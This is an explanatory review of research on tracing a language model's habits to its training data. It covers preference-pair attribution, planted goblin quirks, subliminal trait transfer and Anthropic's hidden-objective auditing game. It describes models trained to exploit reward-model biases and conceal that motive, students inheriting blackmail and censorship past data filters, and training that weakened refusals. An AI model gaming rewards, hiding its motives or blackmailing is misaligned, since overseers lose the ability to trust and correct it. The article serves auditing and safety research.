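| Both comply, accepted one is longer | (0, 2) | 0.32 |

The third pair doesn't involve refusals but still gets a positive score, because the probe also picked up the change in length. In the real data, scores ranged from −0.63 to 0.59.

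The researchers checked the probe by adding it to the SFT checkpoint's activations. The model then complied with many more harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, but hardly any more harmful requests that didn't. The probe had therefore captured the specific behaviour and not just a general tendency to comply.

In one of the highest-ranked pairs, the prompt was a request for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. The accepted response was the poem, and the rejected one was a refusal. In the lowest-ranked pairs, the refusal was accepted. GPT-4o chose the accepted responses using criteria that don't directly reward refusing a harmful request, and a refusal will usually score badly for following instructions. This may be why so many compliant responses won, although Xiao and Aranguri did not test it.

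### What happened after retraining

The researchers then edited the dataset of 378,000 pairs in several ways and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint each time.

| Change to the training data | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with a response from any of four source models | 84% |

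The first row is the best evidence about the cause. Removing 8% of the pairs got rid of most of the behaviour, and the remaining 37% of it must have come from other pairs or from elsewhere in training. Swapping the labels worked better, but it tests the cause less directly because it also gave the model thousands of new examples in which the refusal was preferred. The rewritten responses in Luo and colleagues' experiments have a similar limitation.

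The 84% is harder to compare with the other figures. Twenty models wrote the responses, and the researchers looked for the four whose accepted responses appeared most often near the top of the ranking. If all 20 had contributed equally, removing four would delete about 37% of the pairs, more than four times as many as in the first row. Each ranking method also produced a different set of four, and the most effective set came from a variant of the probe that used each pair's best match among the 150 behaviour vectors. The result is useful to a developer who wants a quick fix, but it doesn't establish that those four models caused the problem.

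Xiao and Aranguri compared their probe with two other ways of ranking the pairs. One was LESS, the gradient method described in the previous section, which they adapted to DPO. The other was an LLM judge, GPT-5-mini, which scored both responses in each pair for toxicity. When they removed 30,000 pairs, the probe's ranking reduced the behaviour most. When they removed the fewest pairs, LESS and the judge both did better. The second result matters to an auditor who wants to read a few clear examples, because they would look only at the top of the ranking.

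Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the judge. Kowal and colleagues found an even larger gap in speed between simple probes and gradient methods. But the $30 excludes the cost of building the probe. To find the 150 prompts used to build it, the researchers sampled 100 responses to each of 8,000 requests, with and without a formatting instruction, from two checkpoints. GPT-5-mini scored all 3.2 million of these responses, whereas the judge scored only about 756,000 to rank the dataset. The gradient method used the same 150 prompts, so it has the same added cost, but the judge needs only a description of the behaviour. The probe is cheapest for an auditor who already has examples of the behaviour or plans to search several datasets for it.

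The repairs had small side effects. Filtering did not noticeably harm the model's performance in mathematics or instruction following, while swapping labels slightly lowered its mathematics score. Both repairs made the model a little more likely to refuse harmless requests.

All this required the researchers to know which behaviour they were looking for. In a final experiment, they instead compared random test prompts with random training pairs and grouped those with similar vectors. One group contained longer greetings, another changes in formatting, and two contained harmful requests that the model had begun to comply with. In one of those two, the preferred training responses were refusals, so the model had moved away from the behaviour those pairs favoured. The researchers don't claim that this method alone would have found the effect of formatting instructions.

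### Predicting a habit before training

In Goodfire's second study, *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to find such behaviours before training on the data. They worked mainly with Dolci, about 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 made for Olmo 3. They first used supervised fine-tuning to train Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on Ai2's open data, then ran the preference pairs through the resulting model, which had not yet been trained on them.

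Their main tool was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature might respond to apologies, for example, or to links. The prediction then works as follows:

1. Group features that tend to be active together. This gave 814 clusters, which serve as rough concepts.
2. Run the model on both responses in every pair and record which features are active on more than 1% of the tokens in each response.
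3. For each pair and each cluster, subtract the number of features active in the rejected response from the number active in the chosen one, and divide by the size of the cluster. If a cluster has ten features, with six active in the chosen response and two in the rejected one, the score is 0.4.
4. Sort the pairs into 512 groups by the concepts that appear in either response, ignoring which response won.
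5. Compare each concept's average score inside a group with its average outside. Keep only differences that have the same sign in both halves of the data.

A positive difference predicts that preference training will strengthen the concept for that kind of content. Step 5 compares pairs inside the group with pairs outside it because chosen responses may be longer in general, which would make nearly every concept look favoured. In step 4, the researchers grouped pairs without using which response won, because grouping by winning concepts would have guaranteed groups in which those concepts won.

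This is the global view. In a second, prompt-specific view, one picks a type of prompt and looks for concepts that separate chosen from rejected responses to it. This view is therefore better suited to habits that appear only on certain prompts, such as questions about physics.

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on Dolci with DPO and sampled its responses before and after training. They measured how much each concept's activity had changed and compared this with the prediction. The global predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the measured changes (R² = 0.9), and the prompt-specific predictions accounted for 58% (R² = 0.58).

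This is an impressive result, but it doesn't mean the method catches 90% of unwanted habits, because a few large, common changes, such as heavier formatting, can produce a high R² even if the method misses rare ones. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so the figure applies to prompts like those in training. An auditor looking for an odd habit in an odd context depends more on the prompt-specific view, and the types of prompt it finds often make up only about 0.1% of the data. Goodfire's announcement, *Predictive Data Debugging*, gives only the higher figure.

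### Goblins in half of all responses

The researchers planted a goblin habit in Llama-3.1-8B to check their repairs against a known answer. They rewrote about 5% of the SFT responses (87,000) to include goblins. They also replaced about 5% of the preference pairs (13,680) with pairs in which only the chosen response mentioned goblins. Changing only the preference pairs would have required more aggressive training, which damaged the model's other abilities.

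The resulting model mentioned goblins in about 50% of its responses to a set of reasoning and mathematics tasks. When asked to explain sarcoidosis, a lung disease, to a five-year-old, it described "tiny, sneaky goblins" making clumps in a pillow. OpenAI's models, which developed the habit naturally, mentioned goblins far less often, at least outside the Nerdy personality.

Bhalla and colleagues then repeated the preference training with four different repairs:

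- Inoculation prompting told the model to use the word "goblin" several times, but only during training.
- Activation steering pushed the model's activations towards goblins during training, so that the weights had less need to change.
- Token filtering left out the parts of the training text that a goblin detector flagged.
- Reward shaping reduced the credit that a response got for mentioning goblins.

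Reward shaping is the easiest to follow in detail. With this repair, the loss for one pair is:

loss = −log σ(β × Δ + λ × (s⁺ − s⁻))

- Δ is how far the model has moved towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one since training began, and β is a constant.
- s⁺ and s⁻ are the goblin scores of the chosen and rejected responses.
- λ sets the strength of the correction. Ordinary DPO has λ = 0.
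- σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

A pair's effect on the weights is proportional to 1 − σ(…). At the start of training, Δ is 0, so this factor is 0.5 under ordinary DPO. With λ = 4, the value the researchers used for goblins, and a goblin score that is 1 higher for the chosen response, the factor falls to 0.018, so the pair has almost no effect. Pairs whose two responses have the same goblin score train the model as usual.

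All four repairs substantially reduced the goblins. The study charts the remaining rates without printing the values, so it gives no exact ranking of the four. It reports that token filtering was less reliable for broad traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence. Filtering worked better on goblins because that habit consists of using a particular word.

The announcement describes the experiment as proof that Goodfire "can find and fix the bug". The paper supports the claim about fixing better than the claim about finding. To build the goblin detector, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini write responses with and without goblins, then took the difference between the model's average activations on the two sets. This method relied on their already knowing what to look for. The paper doesn't describe a blind test in which somebody searched the altered dataset without knowing about the goblins.

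### Weakened refusals were fixable

The search of the unaltered Dolci data found problems that nobody had planted. The most serious was that some pairs favoured complying with harmful requests, often because the request was framed as fiction. One prompt described a fictional world without ethics and asked for help finding a drug dealer there. The chosen response complied, and the rejected one refused.

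Bhalla and colleagues tested two main repairs on four models. One dropped the 5% of pairs that most strongly favoured compliance over refusal. The other applied reward shaping with a negative λ, which gives extra weight to refusals instead of cancelling them. The table gives the average share of harmful responses on several safety tests. The largest model, Tulu 3 70B, used an older set of Ai2's preference data.

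| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | DPO with 5% of pairs dropped | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% |

Filtering out the pairs brought every model back to its starting rate or below it, which is good evidence that those pairs had caused the damage. Scores on general tests changed by about one percentage point at most. Reward shaping lowered the rate further, but it also made the models refuse more harmless requests. OLMo 3 7B complied with 98.0% of them after ordinary DPO, 93.2% after filtering and 80.4% after reward shaping. Filtering therefore looks like the better repair for most purposes.

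### Fish, links and physics were not

The prompt-specific view showed narrower behaviours. One group of pairs involved requests for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The chosen responses told the story in detail, while the rejected ones politely declined. Other pairs favoured responses full of links to resources on sensitive subjects, and most of the links the trained model produced did not work. A third group favoured responses that praised the user for asking about physics, and the trained model praised even questions containing nonsense equations. Training on a fourth group made the model better at recognising which test dataset a description referred to, which could make its test results less trustworthy.

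The researchers tested each behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B with 100 prompts. The last column of the table shows how much of the increase from DPO the best repair undid.

| Behaviour | Measure | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Best repair | Increase undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatulence stories | Strength of the genre's features | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 | 7% |
| Recognising test datasets | Share identified | 8% | 25% | 23% | 12% |
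| Invented links | Number of dead links | 37 | 412 | 354 | 15% |
| Praise for nonsense physics | Rating from 1 to 7 | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 | 44% |

Only the reduction in links was statistically significant, so the 44% for physics could be partly luck. Some repairs made the problem slightly worse. For example, removing the group of prompts that contained the flatulence stories, about 0.3% of the data, raised the score from 3.87 to 3.91.

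The model still learned to write these stories after the researchers removed the preference pairs that plainly rewarded them, so the pairs that looked like the cause were not necessary. The researchers then found a much larger group of similar stories in the SFT data. They suspect that the model learned the genre in that earlier stage and that other preference pairs, perhaps ones favouring compliance with odd requests, then strengthened it.

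Similarly, much of the increase in links probably came from a broader preference for responses that look thorough and authoritative. The researchers removed 9,732 pairs because of links in the chosen response, but the model still produced 354 dead links. Goodfire acknowledges that it only partly fixed the links and the physics praise, and suggests that rewriting the data may work better.

### What made the goblins easier

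The planted test predicted success on refusals but not on the four narrow behaviours, so its value depends on how closely a natural problem resembles the goblins. Three differences seem to matter most.

The first is the quantity of data. Goblins appeared in about 5% of both the SFT data and the preference pairs, whereas the flatulence stories made up about 0.3% of the pairs. The researchers see the same pattern in sycophancy. They found little clearly sycophantic data outside the physics questions, and even strong reward shaping hardly changed the model's general sycophancy.

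Goblins are also easy to separate from everything else, and on 200 test prompts the goblin detector perfectly distinguished responses with the trait from those without it. A detector for praise of bad physics, by contrast, has to separate it from politeness, encouragement and legitimate agreement. The researchers had trouble separating traits even with simple formatting. They tried to reduce bold type, em dashes, emoji, tables and horizontal lines one at a time, and counted the results with a text search. Token filtering and reward shaping brought the rates closest to their levels before DPO. The repairs worked reasonably well on these natural and harmless habits, but most attempts to reduce one kind of formatting also reduced the others.

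The researchers knew the source of every mention of goblins, but a habit that arises naturally may have sources in several training stages. Repairing the preference data can undo only what preference training added.

Rosser and Lee, who don't work for Goodfire, found an even sharper contrast between planted and natural behaviours in SFT data. A model trained on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary ones gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing 6,000 examples at random lowered this to 13.9%. Removing those that a probe ranked highest lowered it to 2.7%, and removing those that an LLM judge chose lowered it to zero. For the natural habits mentioned in the previous section, removing the top 10% of examples usually worked no better than removing 10% at random. Even deleting all the bold markers from the training text did not reduce the share of responses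 with bold type.

Refusal was the only natural behaviour that Rosser and Lee could clearly reduce by filtering. This suggests that both Goodfire studies got their best results on an unusually favourable target. Rosser and Lee suspect that the base model already had most of the other habits as part of an assistant persona, and that almost any chat training brings them out. Training on coding problems alone produced many of them. Their experiment used only about 25,000 examples and a limited form of fine-tuning, so filtering might work better in a full training run.

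*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which plants behaviours during Olmo's preference training, reports that the training method and the way researchers generated the data affect how easily interpretability tools can detect the behaviours. Success with one goblin model is therefore weak evidence even about other models with planted goblin behaviour.

A harder version of Goodfire's test would cost little compared with training a commercial model. One team could add mentions of goblins to 0.1% of the preference pairs, only in answers about household repairs, and leave some ordinary playful answers in the SFT data. A second team, told nothing about goblins, would search the data, name the habit and try to remove it. The second team's success rate would be much stronger evidence of the chances of finding another quirk like the flatulent fish.

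## Can a habit be traced when the data do not show it?

Goodfire's searches worked because the problem appeared in the training text in some form, such as a goblin, a link or a missing refusal. Some habits are much less visible in the data. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples in Rosser and Lee's SFT data combined "valid" with a word like "feeling" or "concern", yet filtering did not stop the model from telling users that their feelings were valid. Perhaps the model learned the habit from patterns spread across the rest of the data.

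To test that possibility, researchers need a habit that certainly came from the data but that nobody can see there. They have mostly used a fondness for owls.

### Owls in lists of numbers

In July 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They used a system prompt to instruct OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls, then had this "teacher" continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't a plain list and fine-tuned a "student", a copy of GPT-4.1 nano without the owl prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% afterwards.

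The controls ruled out the simplest explanations. Students trained on lists from a teacher without the owl prompt showed no such rise, so training on numbers alone didn't cause it. Putting the lists into a model's prompt, without training on them, didn't produce the preference either. The effect also largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. If the numbers had contained a code for "owl" that any model could read, the student's base model should have mattered much less.

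### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that helps explain the role of the shared base model. A simplified version takes a few lines.

Let θ₀ be the weights that teacher and student start from. Making the teacher fond of owls changes its weights by a small amount Δ. On any given input, its outputs then change by about JΔ, where J is the table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. The student still has the weights θ₀ and trains to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. One training step of size η changes its weights by:

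student's step = η × JᵀJΔ

To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by Δ:

Δᵀ × (η × JᵀJΔ) = η × ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. This guarantee does not hold for a student with other starting weights, because its J is different and its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons unrelated to owls.

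In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah report an extreme case in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. A student network trained only on random noise inherited its teacher's ability to read digits, provided the two started from the same weights.

The proof covers one small training step and assumes that the student is trained on the teacher's full outputs, meaning the probability of every possible next token. The owl student was trained for many steps, and only on the numbers sampled from the teacher, so something else must explain why the preference survived.

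### How numbers can carry a preference

*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* traces the effect to "divergence tokens", the rare points where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different tokens. Leaving these tokens out of training removed most of the transfer. Training a single early layer of the student was enough to pass on the preference. The effect was fragile, and paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

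*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that the student learns a steering vector from such tokens. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction. In two open models, the teacher's system prompt had almost the same effect as adding one such vector, and the student learned a vector pointing in the same direction during fine-tuning. When no single vector could reproduce a system prompt's effect well, that effect did not pass to the student.

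An owl vector makes a model talk about owls and also slightly changes which numbers it picks, in a way specific to that model. A student model with the same internals can reproduce those numbers more accurately by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference for owls. In a different model, the same vector would affect the numbers differently, so the preference does not transfer.

The choice of optimiser also matters. The examples consistently push the student towards the vector, but each has only a small effect. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam scale their steps so that a few examples with unusually large gradients can't outweigh the rest. The language models did not learn the preference without an adaptive optimiser.

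Someone reading the lists would not see any of this. Suppose, hypothetically, that the owl prompt raises the chance of a number starting with 7 from 10% to 10.5%. By the formula used earlier for goblin rates, reliably detecting the difference would take about 58,000 numbers from each of two teachers, one with the owl prompt and one without. An auditor with only the owl teacher's lists has nothing to compare them with. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* warns that standard checks of training data would miss the signal altogether.

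The student's behaviour can mislead as well. Fine-tuning on almost any data may change which animal or tree a model names as its favourite, so a rise in owls is not enough to show that the teacher's preference got through. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) therefore pairs every teacher with a matched one that follows the same procedure without the trait. It also helps to plant several preferences and test every student for all of them. Here is an invented result for two students:

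| Student trained on | Rise in "owl" | Rise in "dolphin" |
|---|---|---|
| Lists from the owl teacher | 30 points | 12 points |
| Lists from the dolphin teacher | 22 points | 14 points |

The 30-point rise is less impressive given that the dolphin student gained 22 points on owls. On average, students gained 22 points on their own teacher's animal and 17 on the other, so only about 5 points can be attributed to the teacher's preference. Researchers who test many animals and report only the ones that worked will also make the effect look more reliable than it is. In Cloud and colleagues' own experiments, a preference for sequoias passed to GPT-4.1 nano through numbers but not through code.

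### Hereditary traits

Few developers train chat models on lists of random numbers, but many train them on ordinary answers written by another model. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, from June 2026, calls the habits a student model may pick up from those answers "hereditary traits". It examines three in Gemini: expressing distress when users repeatedly tell it it is wrong, doubting that the year is 2026, and blackmailing someone in a contrived test scenario. The doubt about the date is a natural quirk, or close to one.

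The researchers trained copies of the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data. One copy trained on the answers in that data, which came from other companies' models, and another on answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Date confusion and blackmail appeared only with Gemini's answers, not with those from Olmo's data or from two other Chinese models. Since the prompts were identical, these traits must have come from the answers. Distress depended much more on the prompts than on which model answered them.

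They then looked for the part of the data responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. The researchers tried changing only those:

| Date-related prompts | All other prompts | Date confusion after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Present |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | Absent |
| Removed | Gemini's answers | Present, almost unchanged |

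Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 prompts that involved role-play. The swap showed that the dates and the role-play mattered, but an auditor who ran only the deletion test would have concluded that they didn't. Google DeepMind thinks that when developers delete the clearest examples, the student still learns the behaviour from milder or related examples in the remaining answers. A replacement answer prevents this by teaching the student to do something else in that situation. This is also why Luo and colleagues could change a model's behaviour by rewriting examples when deleting them had no reliable effect.

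Ordinary subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different weights. Simple copying doesn't fit the results either, because the student showed less date confusion than its teacher but more blackmail.

Arthur Conmy reproduced the phenomenon with open models. *GhostBusters*, by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, reports that in his work negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship all passed from teacher to student, and that filtering out the obvious examples did not prevent this. Conmy mostly paired teachers and students from different model families, to make subliminal learning less likely.

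In the censorship experiment, the teacher was a Qwen model that often denies documented facts about politically sensitive events in China. Conmy had it answer 20,000 general prompts, and a classifier flagged only four of them as touching on such subjects. A small Llama base model trained on the answers to the rest denied about 35% of the documented facts, up from about 1% before training. Adding 660 prompts about China with answers from a more honest model lowered the rate to about 5%.

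Stricter filtering, which removed nearly twice as many answers, lowered the student's average negative-emotion score only from 0.68 to 0.63 on a ten-point scale, a difference within the variation between runs. In another experiment, distillation raised the blackmail rate from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the role-play prompts left the rate at 26%, but having another model answer those prompts cut it to 8.7%.

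A model trained on another model's outputs doesn't always pick up its traits. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning written by DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model. They then asked matched pairs of questions, such as one about the famine of China's Great Leap Forward and one about the Soviet famine in Ukraine, and four judge models scored the answers for censorship. The teacher scored 45 points higher on the Chinese questions than on their counterparts. The student showed no significant gap, much like GPT-OSS before this training. The researchers work for CTGT, a company that sells models trained in a similar way, so they have a commercial interest in the result, but they released the questions and the models for others to check.

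Two differences from Conmy's experiment could explain the disagreement. The financial data covered a narrow subject, and GPT-OSS was already a finished chat model with its own way of answering political questions, whereas Conmy's Llama still had to learn how an assistant answers any question. Neither explanation has been tested directly, and a narrow subject may not stop a habit from transferring. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, trained students on a teacher that rationalises gambles it favours. The students could learn to rationalise breaking a rule even from dilemmas in which no answer broke one.

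### GhostBusters

Conmy's experiments show that a trait can survive filtering, but they don't identify what in the remaining answers carries it. Rosser and colleagues argued on 26 November 2026 that proxy tasks are an underrated way to make progress on this. A proxy task is an easier problem that stands in for the real one and has a known answer. Theirs uses the public Phantom Transfer datasets, in which a teacher model with a planted preference for a subject answers ordinary requests and a filter removes explicit references to that subject.

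The detailed results below come from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a satirical summary written by an AI model. The four subjects were Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin and the United Kingdom. The data contained 4,000 responses from the teacher with the preference, each with a clean counterpart. Google's Gemma 3 12B was both teacher and student.

The first task was to identify the preference without being told what it was. Rosser and colleagues' method, GradDiff, is unsupervised, so it uses no labelled examples of the trait. Its name and the paired data suggest that it compares the gradients that the two versions of the data produce, much as the competing method ActDiff would compare activations. It outputs a set of labelled internal features, which a person can read as clues to the preference.

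The work on steering vectors suggests why gradients would be a good place to look. If every response pushes the student slightly in the same direction, averaging over many responses will reveal that direction. Suppose the push is a tenth as large as the random variation between responses, so that it is undetectable in a single response. Averaging over 4,000 responses shrinks the random variation by a factor of √4,000, or about 63, which leaves the push about six times as large as the variation that remains.

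GradDiff produced a related theme for all four subjects: US politics for Reagan, devotional language for Catholicism, Soviet history for Stalin and British spelling for the United Kingdom. ActDiff's labels were less clearly related to the subjects. GradDiff's result is good, but its themes are broader than the subjects. Someone who already knows the subject is Reagan will find "US politics" convincing, but an auditor who doesn't know would have to guess whether the subject was a politician, and which one. Running the method on two clean datasets would show how often it produces equally suggestive labels when there is nothing to find.

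"British spelling" also shows that whether a trait is hidden depends on how one looks for it. A filter for mentions of Britain will miss "colour" and "organise", though any reader can see them. Unlike the fragile preference in the number lists, the trait in this kind of data survives even when another model paraphrases every response. At least some of it therefore probably lies in meaning or style, where a reader who knew what to look for might have found it.

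In the second task, the researchers knew the subject and tried to remove the preference by replacing responses with their clean counterparts. They compared an LLM judge, MAGIC (an attribution method that calculates influence through the actual training steps), and SwapMagic (a new version of MAGIC designed for replacements). The table shows how often the student mentioned the subject after the researchers replaced 1% of the responses, or about 40.

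| How the researchers chose the 1% | Mention rate |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 63% |
| At random | 61% |
| LLM judge | 54% |
| MAGIC | 37% |
| SwapMagic | 31% |

It is surprising that changing 40 of 4,000 responses halved a habit, when Rosser and Lee achieved so little by deleting thousands. The result suggests that the signal was less evenly spread than one might expect. Replacing responses generally worked better than deleting them, as it did in Google DeepMind's experiments. But random replacements also helped, so part of the benefit came from adding clean data.

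The researchers say their methods were slow and expensive, and might be hard to apply to frontier models. They call Phantom Transfer "an unrealistically favourable proxy task", because the effect of a small change to the data is unusually easy to estimate there. Preliminary attempts in more realistic settings failed. An auditor would also seldom have a clean counterpart for every response. So for now, the case for proxy tasks is that they have produced methods worth trying elsewhere, though none of those methods has yet explained a natural hereditary trait.

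### Looking for the habit in the student

If a habit is not visible in the text, an auditor can look at how training changed the model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes doing this with several datasets from the same teacher model. Each dataset teaches the student model different skills, but a trait of the teacher should change the student in much the same way every time. The method searches for the change that is most consistent across the datasets.

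The method will miss a trait that is encoded differently in different datasets, and it can't establish that what it finds is a trait. The paper argues that missing such traits matters little, since a trait that transfers erratically won't appear reliably in the student model. That is too optimistic for habits tied to a context, such as the Nerdy goblins, which an auditor would still have wanted to find.

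*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares individual neurons before and after fine-tuning. It reports that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours from the weights, and subliminal learning was one of the test cases. The comparison requires the model from before fine-tuning, which a developer will have but an outsider often won't.

Word searches and LLM judges are still the sensible first step, because they take little effort and work very well when the cause is visible in the text. But if they find nothing, or if deleting what they find doesn't change the habit, the data may still be the cause. The next step is to check which model wrote the answers, and whether the habit goes away when a different model answers the same prompts.

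This could affect OpenAI's fix for the goblin habit, because models with the habit may have written some of the answers that passed its filter for creature words. A small experiment could show whether that matters. Researchers would train a goblin habit into a model, have it answer 20,000 ordinary questions, and discard every answer that mentioned a creature. They would then train one student model on the remaining answers and another on answers to the same questions from a copy of the model without the habit. If the first student mentioned goblins more often, filtering out creature words would not be enough, and developers would need a different model to rewrite the answers.

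## What did the first auditing game show?

Most of the studies described so far began with a habit that researchers had already noticed. An auditor given an unfamiliar model has to find its habits first, then work out whether they have anything in common. In March 2025, Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* put people in that position. One group of researchers secretly trained a model with dozens of odd habits that all had the same cause, and four teams tried to discover it.

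### Fifty-two invented biases

The secret group, which Anthropic calls the red team, started with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The team listed 52 fictional errors that reward models might make when they score responses. Anthropic calls these errors biases.

Most of the biases are trivial. According to the list, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even for an omelette, and Python code with camelCase names, although Python programmers normally use snake_case. They also favour responses that give a country's population in brackets, write whole numbers with a decimal point, recommend films or remind people to vote. A few biases are less innocent, such as one in which reward models penalise health advice that tells the user to see a doctor. A model that acted on this bias could do real harm.

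Training had three parts:

1. **Knowledge.** The red team trained the model on synthetic documents that described the biases as fact. They looked like blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts, and many cited an invented Oxford study. Reading them did not make the model exploit the biases.
2. **Exploitation.** The red team then used SFT and reinforcement learning to make the model exploit 47 of the 52 biases.
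3. **Concealment.** At this point the model would readily admit that it wanted a high score. The red team therefore also trained it never to give this reason, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

Anthropic calls the resulting objective "reward model sycophancy", which means doing whatever the model believes reward models rate highly, even when it knows the ratings are flawed.

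### Why the red team held five biases back

A model that adds chocolate to omelettes and film tips to physics answers may have learned 47 separate habits, or one aim that produces all 47. Its behaviour on the trained biases would look the same either way, so the red team left five other biases out of the second stage of training. The model had read about these five, but no training rewarded it for exploiting them.

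The model exploited the five held-out biases, which it should have had no particular tendency to do if it had memorised a list of habits. Learning to add chocolate to recipes, for example, doesn't teach a model to write camelCase. The only connection between the biases is the claim that reward models give them high scores. Anthropic concluded that the model was exploiting the held-out biases to get a high score.

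The test does not rule out another explanation. The documents also described language models that exploit the biases, so training on 47 of the habits might have taught Claude that it was one of those models. It might then have imitated the rest of the description without aiming for high scores.

In a second test, the researchers showed the model some news articles, one of which mentioned a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points. The preference belonged either to reward models or to someone else, such as a mathematician. The researchers then asked about an unrelated article and checked whether the answer followed the preference. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that the gap between how often the model followed reward models' preferences and how often it followed other people's grew by 11 percentage points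 during training. The training documents had never mentioned these preferences, so imitation explains the result less well. However, 11 points is a modest effect for a model whose main aim is supposedly to please reward models.

This is still better evidence than exists for most model organisms. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reviewed how researchers had checked what such models believe, and rated the test with held-out biases among the strongest approaches.

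### The rules of the game

The red team worked behind a strict information barrier, so the four auditing teams, called blue teams, knew nothing about the training. The blue teams had different levels of access. The table combines VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* with a reader's notes on the paper, which share its title, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. The column on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) comes from the notes.

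| Team | Model weights | Sample of training data | SAEs | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | No, could only send prompts | No | No | No |

The teams first investigated freely. The red team then gave them one of the 52 behaviours and asked them to explain its root cause and list any other bad behaviours with the same cause. To win, a team had to say that the model had learned to exploit systematic errors in reward models, and to identify the 52 biases. Samuel Marks, one of the lead authors, told VentureBeat that human teams spend "a few days" on audits like these.

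Four teams are too few to support firm conclusions about access. If exactly one team was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one in four chance that it would be Team 4. That team lacked both the weights and the data, so we can't tell from its failure which mattered more. Skill may also have played a part. One commenter on the LessWrong announcement doubted that Team 4 was as good at extracting secrets as professional jailbreakers, who get models to break their rules.

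The winners' methods are more informative than the score. Chatting with the model produced many odd responses, including a sushi recipe with chocolate. Some auditors asked it to rate its own personality, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Others wrote the opening of its reply as if it were making private notes, and it sometimes continued with a reminder not to mention reward models.

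These results gave the teams something to look for in the training data. Their breakthrough was finding the small share of documents about reward model biases. They could then read the full list of biases or ask the model about them. The concealment training had taught the model not to reveal the reasons for its behavior, but it would still describe the biases as facts about the world.

On the best-performing team, one researcher reached those documents in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence describing an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and checked which SAE features activated. One feature activated most strongly on training text about reward model biases.

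### Quirks as clues

This game is the best argument so far for taking harmless quirks seriously. The chocolate in the recipes was easy to notice and hardly mattered. When an auditor asked about it, the model replied vaguely that chocolate adds depth of flavour. A developer who treated the chocolate as OpenAI first treated the goblins might have just filtered it out, leaving the objective and the other 51 behaviours in place.

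Bad recipes in the training data could explain the chocolate, but not the camelCase or the voting reminders. When quirks have no subject in common, an auditor has reason to suspect that a single training process produced them all. This is only a lead, because natural quirks can also come from many unrelated sources.

Collecting more quirks does not necessarily help. Anthropic later published a run in which an AI auditor investigated the same model. By its 132nd turn, the auditor had attributed the model's quirks to documents about the invented Oxford study, which was close to the right answer. It continued for almost 650 more turns and ended with a list of 139 behaviours, some of which were ordinary chatbot habits, such as giving several examples where one would do. It was now 95% confident that the cause was fabricated training content in general, which it believed extended to beekeeping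 and sewing. Running the same tests on a version of the model from before this training would have shown which habits it already had.

### What each technique revealed

After the game, Anthropic's researchers studied eight auditing techniques on the model, this time knowing the answer.

Semantic search ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. When the query was the winning researcher's sentence about concerning behaviours, it found the crucial documents in the training data as effectively as the SAE had. The sentence and the documents both discuss AI systems misbehaving, so matching by topic was enough. The 90-minute win is therefore weaker evidence than it had seemed that the SAE extracted knowledge the model was hiding.

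Semantic search failed when the researchers started from a quirk. A search for text similar to an omelette recipe with chocolate returned other recipes, which contained no hint of the quirk's cause.

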